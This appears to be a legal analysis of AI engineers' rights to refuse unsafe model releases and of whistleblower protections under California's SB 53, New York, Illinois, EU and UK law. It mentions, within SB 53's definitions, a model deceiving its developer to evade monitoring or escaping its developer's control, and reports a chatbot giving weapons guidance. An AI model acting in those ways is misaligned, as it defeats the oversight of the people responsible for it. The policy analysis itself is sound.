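The Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed that Ortho had dismissed her over the drug, and still ruled against her. But it used the case to create an exception to at-will employment in the state. An employee can sue if her dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". That policy can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics, though a code that serves only the profession's interests probably would not count. The judges quoted a law review's example of an engineer who will lose his job unless he approves a product that fails to meet specifications or minimum standards. Ruth's situation is similar to that engineer's.

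Pierce lost because the oath's promise never to harm anyone was too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. Ortho needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the drug on people and had not yet applied. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial, not harmful, and her lawyer did not plan to call experts to testify about its dangers.

Justice Pashman, dissenting, cited a statute that let the state board revoke a doctor's licence for gross neglect that endangered life. He also cited four more detailed statements of medical ethics, including the Declaration of Helsinki on research with human subjects. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on any of them. An engineer who refuses work should therefore name a specific rule that describes the act she is refusing as precisely as possible.

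Ruth's facts are stronger than Pierce's because she has a failed test rather than a scientific controversy, and no agency like the FDA has to approve the model before Friday. But her IEEE code, which requires her to disclose dangers, has no clause about approving a release, so a court might find it as vague as the oath.

New Jersey has since made codes harder to rely on in court. Hitesman, a nurse, sued his employer, Bridgeway, under the state's whistleblower statute after raising concerns about patient care. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division's Decision To Toss Whistleblower Suit* reports that he needed a law or code that "governs the employer", but the nurses' code governed only him. According to O'Brien, Flynn and Janko, he also had to identify a standard that a court could use to judge Bridgeway's conduct. The codes of the IEEE, ACM and NSPE mainly address individual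 engineers, so they would probably fail the same test. An engineer might avoid the problem by suing under *Pierce* instead of the statute. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions still provide for a *Pierce* claim by someone fired for refusing to do something that would violate public policy.

### Mariani and the merger

Diana Mariani had a much more specific rule to rely on. She was a licensed accountant at Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, a health insurer that was considering a merger with its counterparts in New Mexico and Nevada. Her supervisor told her to identify the merger's benefits, but she could not find any because both other insurers were insolvent. She testified that he threatened to have her fired if she did not produce some. She also objected to several entries in the accounts. The company dismissed her in February 1991 and said it was restructuring the finance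 department.

In *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the Supreme Court of Colorado held that a provision of a professional code can be a source of public policy if it serves the public, tells the professional clearly what to do or avoid, and concerns more than technical matters. A court must also balance the provision against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions. Mariani relied on a rule that accountants must not knowingly misrepresent facts or subordinate their judgement to others. The court thought this rule was clear enough to warn both her and her employer, and sent her claim back for a new trial.

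The court also treated an employee as having refused a task if she objected to it and then did not do it, even if she never announced a refusal. But the employer must have known, or had reason to know, that she believed the act was illegal. Under this approach, Ruth could refuse by leaving the form blank, as long as she had told her manager why.

The judges in *Mariani* wrote about "professional ethical codes" in general, but Colorado's State Board of Accountancy had adopted the rule in the case under a statute and could discipline accountants who broke it. The case is therefore good authority for a licensed engineer who cites her board's rules, but much weaker authority for one who cites the code of a private society such as the IEEE.

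### Green and the rejected aircraft parts

California has settled more of this question, in a way that is unfavorable to private codes. Richard Green had inspected aircraft parts at Ralee Engineering since 1968. He said that from 1990 the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to managers and the company's president, but to nobody outside the company. Ralee corrected its practice for the aircraft maker Northrop but, according to Green, kept sending defective parts to Boeing. In March 1991 the company closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him while keeping some less experienced inspectors.

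The state's courts had already held that public policy must be "tethered to" a constitution or a statute, because judges should not invent policy and employers need fair warning of what might make a dismissal unlawful. Ralee argued that no statute specifically prohibited its practices, but federal aviation regulations required aircraft makers to have procedures for inspecting their own and their suppliers' parts.

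In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that safety regulations can supply the public policy needed for a wrongful dismissal claim if a statute authorises them and they carry out its purpose. The regulations placed the duty on companies like Boeing, but the court did not think this left suppliers free to ship defective parts. Green needed only a reasonable suspicion that Ralee had broken the law. The decision came more than seven years after he lost his job, and it only allowed his case to go to trial.

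The court distinguished Green's case from *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), in which it had refused to let an employee use this kind of lawsuit to enforce his employer's internal policies. Ralee's inspection procedures mattered because they were part of a federal safety scheme. Ruth's limit of two break-ins per hundred attempts comes from an internal test plan, so on its own it would probably not support such a lawsuit.

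### The same words in a licensing rule

Like the test plan, the IEEE's code lacks the legal basis that California requires, because no legislature authorised the IEEE to write it. The same words would have that basis if a licensing board adopted them under a statute.

The best support for this inference is *General Dynamics v. Superior Court*, a 1994 case that the California Supreme Court discussed in *Green*. *General Dynamics* held that an in-house lawyer could usually sue if the company fired him for following a mandatory ethical duty set by a statute or professional rule. The State Bar had adopted the lawyers' rules under a statute, with the court's approval. A licensed engineer could argue that her board's rules have the same legal status.

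The official source must also be specific. In *Lampe v. Presbyterian Medical Center*, a Colorado hospital dismissed a nurse for refusing to reduce her staff's overtime. She thought the reduction would endanger patients, and cited a statute that allowed the nursing board to revoke the licence of a nurse who acted in a way "inconsistent with the health or safety" of patients. The court found this too general. A licensing rule that only told engineers to put safety first could fail for the same reason. A rule against sealing a design that failed a defined test would be much more likely to protect an engineer who refused.

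The rule may also have to apply to the employer's kind of work. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee of a very small firm sue over age discrimination, because the legislature had exempted small firms from the ban. Ruth's company could make a similar argument, because the industrial exemption takes its engineering outside the licensing law. She could reply that Ralee could be sued on the basis of regulations addressed mainly to other companies. But those regulations did not expressly exempt Ralee, so Ruth's company probably has the better argument.

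The inference therefore holds for a licensed engineer doing work that the licensing law covers, if the board has a specific rule. California's board has no obvious rule of this kind, because its code of conduct has no clause about engineers whose judgment is overruled. Texas has a clear rule against performing dangerous engineering, but its courts recognize only a narrow exception. *Green* cites a Texas decision that mostly confined the exception to employees who refuse illegal acts. A Texan engineer would have to persuade a court that breaking the board's rule counts as an illegal act under that exception.

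### Section 1102.5(c) and the septic tanks

In California, subdivision (c) of *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) also bars employers from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation. An employee who wins can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, and the court may order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees.

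The protection is narrower than it looks, as Patrick Nejadian discovered. He ran a Los Angeles County programme that approved septic systems for homes without public sewers. After a wildfire, the county let people rebuild their houses without upgrading their old systems to current standards. Nejadian believed that this broke the plumbing code and refused to approve some of the plans. His managers approved them instead. He testified that his next performance evaluation was worse, that the county ignored his transfer requests, and that it later passed him over for promotion. A jury awarded him almost $300,000.

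In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal overturned the award. It held that an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually have broken the law, and that a judge must decide this before a jury considers the retaliation. Nejadian could not show a violation, partly because the plumbing code allowed exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire. Breaking the county's own rebuilding guidelines would not have been enough, because guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations. The notes to the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection*, now include the requirement of an actual violation.

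An employee who *reports* a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe it happened. An engineer who makes a reasonable mistake about the law can therefore be protected for reporting the release but not for refusing to approve it. This has some logic, because a report leaves the decision to somebody else while a refusal leaves the employer's work undone. But it puts the risk of legal error on the person with the least time to avoid it, since Ruth has only until six o'clock to answer a question that took years to resolve in Nejadian's case.

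Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who warns the government about a dangerous model if the company broke no law by releasing it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies this as the statute's most important gap. An employee who refused to take part in the release would also be unprotected, since subdivision (c) also depends on a breach of the law.

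### When a company's own promise becomes law

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of California's 2025 law SB 53, may narrow this gap. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the duty applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. If a release would breach the published framework, it would also breach a state statute, and section 1102.5(c) should protect an employee who refuses to take part. This conclusion follows from the wording of the two laws, but a court would still have to agree.

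Ruth has a good argument if the published framework contains the limit of two break-ins, or promises that the company will not release a model that exceeds the limits in its test plan. But the framework may say only that the company will assess hacking risks and apply suitable safeguards. Her manager could then claim that the company complies by recording a known limitation and fixing it in the next version. He could also argue that a break-in at a hospital is not the kind of catastrophe the framework covers.

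The company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could perhaps raise the limit on Thursday night, release the model on Friday and publish the change in December. But by the time of the release it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. If the company wanted Ruth's signature to support a misleading summary, she would have a second legal ground for refusing to sign.

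This protection gives companies a reason to keep their policies vague. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned against protecting whistleblowers only when a company breaks its own policy, because this would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". The same is true of refusal, since a company that publishes a limit of two gives its engineers a right to refuse when the model reaches three, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" gives them almost nothing to cite.

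### Laws that protect refusal because of danger

Workplace safety law bases protection on the danger of the work instead of its legality. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to climb onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no reasonable alternative. The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work and Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization all protect workers who leave a place of serious and imminent danger.

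These rights mainly protect workers from danger to themselves, and Ruth is not in danger. The British act also covers steps that an employee takes to protect other people, but the danger must be serious and imminent. She does not know when anyone might use the model to attack a hospital, or which hospital.

American transport law comes closer to what she needs. The *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* protects truck drivers who refuse to drive because they reasonably fear that the vehicle's condition will seriously injure "the employee or the public". A reasonable person in the driver's position must also see a real danger, and the driver must first have asked the employer to correct it. OSHA's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, guidance from the federal workplace safety agency, explains that a driver can keep the protection even if the vehicle turns out to have been safe. Nejadian, by contrast,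 lost because he could not prove he was right about the plumbing code.

OSHA enforces the law. In 2019 it ordered Freight Rite to reinstate a driver the company had fired for refusing to drive in dangerous weather, as reported in ISHN's *Company must reinstate trucker fired for refusing to drive in bad weather* (2019). The driver had told managers that he feared for his own safety and the public's.

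The railway equivalent, the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA), fits Ruth's job even better. Under certain conditions, it protects employees who refuse to authorise the use of safety-related equipment or track that they are responsible for inspecting or repairing. Congress evidently recognised that withholding approval can be a form of refusal, and that the person withholding it may be far from the danger.

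Nuclear workers' right to refuse work, like the right in California, depends on the work being illegal. The *Energy Reorganization Act* protects an employee who refuses to take part in a practice that nuclear law prohibits, if she has told her employer what is unlawful about it. Federal regulations extend this protection to practices that break requirements imposed under the nuclear statutes. The right protects nuclear workers more than it would protect AI company employees, because the nuclear regulator has turned many of the dangers into specific legal requirements.

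The nuclear law also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee only has to show that her refusal contributed to her dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would help the employee in a case like Green's or Mariani's, where the employer blames a restructuring.

New York's labour law protects a wider range of workers than any of these sector laws. An older version, in the *New York Consolidated Laws*, covered refusal only when the employer's practice violated a law, rule or regulation. The current text, published by the New York State Senate, also covers an employee who refuses to take part in a practice that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". If Ruth did the same job in New York, she could rely on that provision without finding a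 law that the release would break.

### What a right to refuse would say

A law for AI engineers could combine these provisions. Its central clause might read:

> An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise a worker for declining to develop, test, approve or release an AI system if the worker reasonably believes that doing so would create a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and has told the employer why.

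"Worker" should include contractors, as the trucking law includes independent drivers. "Approve" matters because approving a release may be the only part engineers like Ruth have in it. The clause applies even if the employer has broken no law or policy, which avoids both Nejadian's problem and the incentive to write vague frameworks.

A reasonable belief should mean one that a competent engineer with the same information could hold. "Substantial and specific danger" would exclude a general conviction that AI is bad for society. Bullock and Arnold point out that federal and Illinois whistleblower laws already use the phrase for reports, so lawmakers have experience with it. The duty to explain gives the employer a chance to fix the fault or show the engineer that she is mistaken.

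The remedy must be quick. Under the trucking law, the Secretary of Labor has 60 days to investigate a complaint and can order reinstatement while the employer contests the findings. The driver can also recover back pay and up to $250,000 in punitive damages, and no employment contract can waive these rights. An AI law would also need to restore lost equity. If Ruth's remaining shares vest evenly over the next two years, each month out of work would cost her about $37,500 in shares at the company's internal price.

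SB 53 does not contain a clause like this. It separately protects certain safety staff who report substantial dangers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This protects them if they report a release, but does not give them a right to refuse to approve it.

### Would one employee get a veto?

Employers would object that such a law would let a single engineer stop a product the legislature had chosen to allow. New Jersey's judges had the same worry about drug research, writing that "chaos would result" if one doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether a project continued.

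But the right to keep one's job does not include the right to stop the project. Ortho continued with loperamide after taking Pierce off it, and Nejadian's managers approved the plans he had refused. The judges in *Pierce* recognised this distinction when they said that their decision did not restrict an employee's right to refuse unethical work, and ruled only on whether the employer could dismiss her for refusing.

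Whether the law gives engineers a veto or only protects their jobs makes a large practical difference. Suppose a release needs ten signatures, and each engineer has a 5% chance of mistakenly refusing to approve a safe model. If the mistakes are independent, about 40% of safe releases will meet at least one refusal. A veto would let each of these refusals block a safe product. If the law only protected the engineers' jobs, a manager could ask another qualified engineer to review the evidence, and most of the delays would probably be short. The law should let the manager reassign the task, but not use the reassignment to demote the engineer who refused it. Pierce thought that Ortho was demoting her even though her pay would have stayed the same.

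The objection is stronger when the employer cannot find a replacement. If the law also required a licensed engineer's seal, and every engineer able to review the model refused, they could together stop a lawful release. That would be a veto in practice, but it would require several engineers to reach the same professional judgement, which is better evidence of danger than one person's conscience.

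Deciding which refusals are reasonable is a more serious difficulty. Most people can judge whether a truck should be on an icy road, but a court would need experts to judge whether eleven break-ins on an easy simulated network show a substantial danger to real hospitals, and the experts might disagree as much as Ruth and her manager do. Some engineers would lose cases they expected to win, and some companies would pay to settle weak claims. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing test thresholds above which a refusal counts as reasonable.

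Ruth should read her company's published framework before six o'clock. If it contains the limit of two break-ins, she can email her manager that approving the release would breach the framework and therefore state law, and section 1102.5(c) would probably protect her refusal. The email would also be an internal report, which requires only a reasonable belief that the release would break the law, though the company could say it dismissed her for the blank form, not the email. If the framework contains no such limit, California probably allows the company to dismiss her for refusing.

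## Whistleblower laws that cover AI developers

California protects an engineer who reports a dangerous release better than one who refuses to approve it. An engineer who reports can be wrong about the law and still be protected, and since January 2026 some safety staff do not have to allege that anyone broke the law. The protection applies if she reports her test results to the state attorney general, but generally not if she sends the same results to the IEEE.

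### California's general law

Section 1102.5(b) of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The section also protects employees who testify before a public body holding an inquiry.

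Subdivision (a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports. Both subdivisions apply even if reporting is one of the employee's duties. This helps Ruth, because her company might otherwise argue that an evaluation engineer who reports a bad test result is only doing her job.

Before 2026, an employee worried about a release would have struggled to name a law it might break, but SB 53 now sets several rules that a company could violate. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives two examples of breaches an employee could report: a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and a violation of the company's published safety policy. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, adds a failure to tell the state about a critical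 safety incident on time. The deadline is normally 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Any employee can report these breaches, whether or not they work on safety.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 lets a smaller group, called covered employees, report some dangers even if the company has obeyed the law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

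Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. They also include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if this causes death, injury or property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

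LawAI points out that a court could read "covered employee" broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Ruth tests models for dangerous abilities, so she probably qualifies on either reading.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. Section 1107 defines that as a "foreseeable and material risk" that something a frontier developer does with a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single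 incident" in which a foundation model does one of the following:

1. It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
3. It evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

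The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

The second item is a problem for Ruth. According to LawAI, it excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, however large, and she is mainly worried about criminals directing the model to attack hospitals. She could argue that a criminal who types one request and leaves the model to work all night is not meaningfully supervising it. The wording leaves room for that argument, but she would risk her job by relying on it.

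The threshold of 50 people harmed in a single incident is another obstacle. If criminals used the model in ten separate attacks that each killed ten patients, 100 people would die, but no attack would come close to the threshold. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York law, which can protect a report about serious harm to one person.

### Who falls outside SB 53

Early drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the final amendment covered only employees. The newspaper adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Companies often hire contractors to test safety. A contractor who found the same eleven break-ins as Ruth might have no protection under either California law. If he had worked full-time for one company for long enough, he could try to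 persuade a court that he was an employee.

SB 53 also does not cover the staff of independent evaluation groups. Engineers at a frontier developer who are not responsible for safety can report a breach of SB 53 under the general law, but not a catastrophic danger that involves no breach. The same is true of safety staff at companies that have never trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, because SB 53 does not treat those companies as frontier developers.

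### What a whistleblower could win

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets a covered employee sue if the company punishes her for a report, and recover her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company, as in nuclear whistleblower law.

Ruth can also ask for a temporary court order before the trial. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the order kept Ruth in her job, her shares could continue to vest.

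Another Californian law, SB 497, presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative. The employer can rebut the presumption. A company that dismissed Ruth the week after her report would be well within the 90 days.

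The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for some other breaches of SB 53. A company with annual revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes, so any real deterrent will have to come from lawsuits.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025) criticised the act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with this kind of channel and with requiring companies to post employees' rights at work. Monthly updates are too slow for a release on Friday. Anonymity may not help Ruth much either,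 since few people at her company could have run the hospital test.

A report to the attorney general might not stop the release. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change their plans. SB 53 may therefore protect Ruth for making a report that the attorney general can do little about.

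### A lawsuit against xAI

The clearest public attempt by an AI employee to use these laws in 2026 relies on the older one. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives only his side.

Kim says he warned colleagues from January 2025 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He proposed stronger tests and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. He also studied racial and political bias in Grok, sent a report to the legal department and presented his findings to Elon Musk. On 15 September 2025, three days after he updated Musk on the project, his supervisor dismissed him, saying it was "not working out".

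Kim made all these reports inside the company, which section 1102.5(b) allows. But he must show that he had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a breach of the law. His lawyers cite statutes on weapons, consumer protection and unfair competition, and a California provision on AI and discrimination. The weapons argument depends partly on what xAI knew, or had reason to know, about users who intended violence. A company with millions of users could plausibly deny knowing any particular user's plans.

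SB 53 would have made part of Kim's case easier. He had moved full-time to the safety team and was collecting data on catastrophic risks, so he would probably have been a covered employee. The law includes expert help with a biological weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk, and he would not have needed to show that xAI had broken a weapons statute. His complaints about bias would still have fallen outside that definition. But xAI dismissed him two weeks before SB 53 was enacted, and his lawsuit does not rely on it.

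He also claims that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, and seeks damages for the loss. A ruling on that claim would matter to anyone with a grant like Ruth's.

Other employees may have used SB 53 without the public knowing. The act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Outsiders have found possible breaches of the act. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe this could report it to the attorney general under section 1102.5(b).

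SB 53 may still change. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the July hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state was still deciding how to implement the law in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examined its options.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR (2026), in an updated guide for lab staff, describes it as very similar to SB 53, with a more detailed safety framework and faster incident reports. New York's labour law already protects employees and contractors who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to the public, so RAISE will mainly add legal duties whose breach they can report.

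Illinois has gone further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The whistleblower provisions start on 1 January 2027, a year before the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Engineers will therefore have fewer breaches to report in the first year.

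For disclosures by covered employees, the Illinois law lists much the same recipients as California's and adds the state's emergency management agency. It also amends the general Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosures of any violation of the new law, without naming a recipient. METR thinks the amendment may therefore protect a disclosure to the press or the public. If so, it should also protect one to the IEEE, a union or an outside safety group. A court might still decide that the legislature meant the usual recipients but failed to list them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the AI law creates no private right to sue, so an employee would probably have to sue under the general act.

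### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, as long as they learned of the breach through work. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. If an employer punishes someone who has made a protected report, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

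The whistleblower must point to a breach of EU law, but the AI Act makes more dangers count as breaches. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply, lists cyber offence among those risks, whether or not the model acts alone. An engineer in Dublin with Ruth's test results could therefore argue that releasing the model without better safeguards would breach the act, even if a human criminal would direct every attack.

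She could report it inside the company or to a public authority, including the European AI Office, which has an online tool for whistleblowers. The directive also protects disclosures to the public in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The proposal does not seem to have delayed the whistleblower protection. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the protection would become enforceable that August, and METR's update of 28 July still gave 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Office could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

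Ruth cannot rely on the directive because California law governs her contract. She could report through the AI Office's tool, but California protects reports about breaches of American laws, so she would probably not be protected if she reported that the company had broken only the EU's act. Companies that sign the code promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks. That promise may cover her, but she would have trouble enforcing it in a California court because it is a commitment under the EU's code.

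### The United Kingdom

British law has no special rules for AI staff, but it may protect them better than SB 53 does. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a likely threat to someone's health or safety. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the law, 50 victims or a model acting on its own. The Act also covers agency staff and many contractors.

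A worker faces a stricter test the further from her employer she takes the information. She can tell her employer or a lawyer fairly freely. She can also tell a regulator on an official list if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true. The list includes the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive, but a model that can attack hospitals does not fall clearly within either one's remit.

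She can tell anyone else, including a professional society or a union, only if she is not acting for personal gain and the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. In most cases she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. To judge whether the disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received the information and how serious the problem was. A British engineer whose manager had ignored her would therefore have a better case for a confidential message to the IEEE than for a public post with the logs attached.

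Dismissing an employee for making a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, and there is no cap on compensation. If the employee applies within seven days, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying them until the case is decided. A contract cannot remove these rights.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would create a national US rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version with bipartisan support. On 20 August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

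The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. The permitted recipients include the US attorney general, regulators, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. A whistleblower who won their case could get their job back with double back pay, and the company could not use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court.

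Gitau and colleagues support the bill but found several gaps, and at least four of them would affect a case like Ruth's.

The bill protects a report about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Ruth's manager could say he responded by recording a known limitation and planning a repair. She would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that his response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which they could not find in any other federal whistleblower law.

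Ruth's best legal argument may be that the release would breach California law by violating the company's published framework. The federal bill does not cover breaches of state law, so it would not protect a report based on that argument alone.

The bill does not cover staff at independent evaluation groups whose contracts are with their own organisation and not with the AI company, but they may see a company hide a bad result or misreport it to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

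The bill also does not mention shares. Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. If a court left equity out, double back pay would come to between 86% and 112% of what such an engineer had lost, so a remedy that looks like a penalty for the company might only replace her normal pay.

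The group's other proposals include court orders to protect whistleblowers before trial, protection for people who refuse unlawful orders, and fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. It also wants to protect staff on work visas, who could lose both their jobs and their right to stay in the country.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
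| California, section 1102.5(b) | Employees | A breach of the law | Government agency, manager, or colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | State attorney general, federal authority, manager, or covered colleague able to investigate | Lawsuit; temporary court order; legal fees |
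| New York labour law | Employees and contractors | A breach of the law; a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body | Lawsuit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Covered employees; employees generally for breaches | Catastrophic danger; a breach of the act | Listed authorities and managers; no recipient named for breaches | Probably a lawsuit under the general whistleblower act |
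| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors and others with a link through work | A breach of the AI Act | Employer or public authority; the public in limited cases | Remedies in national law; employer must justify the punishment |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | Danger to anyone's health or safety; a breach of a legal duty | Employer, lawyer or listed regulator; others on stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation; interim pay |
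| Federal bill (not law) | Employees, former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law; a danger the company has not properly addressed | Manager, federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement; double back pay |

### Telling a professional society, a union or a safety group

Neither Californian law protects Ruth for telling the IEEE, a union or an evaluation group such as METR, because these are private bodies outside her company. New York's labour law and the federal bill have the same limit. The EU directive is poorly suited to private reports, since a confidential message to a professional society is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public. However, it preserves national rules that protect workers who consult their unions. Only the UK clearly allows disclosures to private outside bodies, under its stricter conditions, though Illinois may soon allow them for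 breaches of its new act.

These limits could decide a dispute like the one at OpenAI. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the company says it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Sending a test result outside the company may be a protected disclosure or a breach of contract, depending on who receives it.

A licensing board is different because it is a government agency. If a Californian engineer has reasonable cause to believe that her company is breaking the law, section 1102.5(b) protects her if she tells the board. Licensing AI engineers would therefore let them report lawbreaking, with legal protection, to another agency that understood engineering. But SB 53's shorter list of recipients does not include state boards, so unless legislators added the board to that list, engineers could not safely tell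 it about a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

The best reason to add professional bodies is their expertise. LawAI warns that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services need specialist knowledge to judge reports about AI, and engineering societies have members who could help. Society members assessed the engineers' concerns in the BART and Edgerton cases. A society could also tell an engineer she was mistaken before she risked her job.

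A statute that named professional bodies as recipients of safety reports would also make the ethics codes easier to follow. The NSPE and ACM codes tell engineers to report a danger to an "appropriate authority" or "appropriate parties", and the statute would identify some of them.

Trade secrets are a strong reason for caution. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Engineering societies pose a similar problem because their members work for competing companies. An IEEE volunteer who reviewed Ruth's logs might work for one of her company's rivals.

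Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a professional society. It may not even protect a covered employee who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, although SB 53 stops her employer from using a contract to prevent the report. Letting employees report to more recipients would be of little use until Congress or a court closed that gap.

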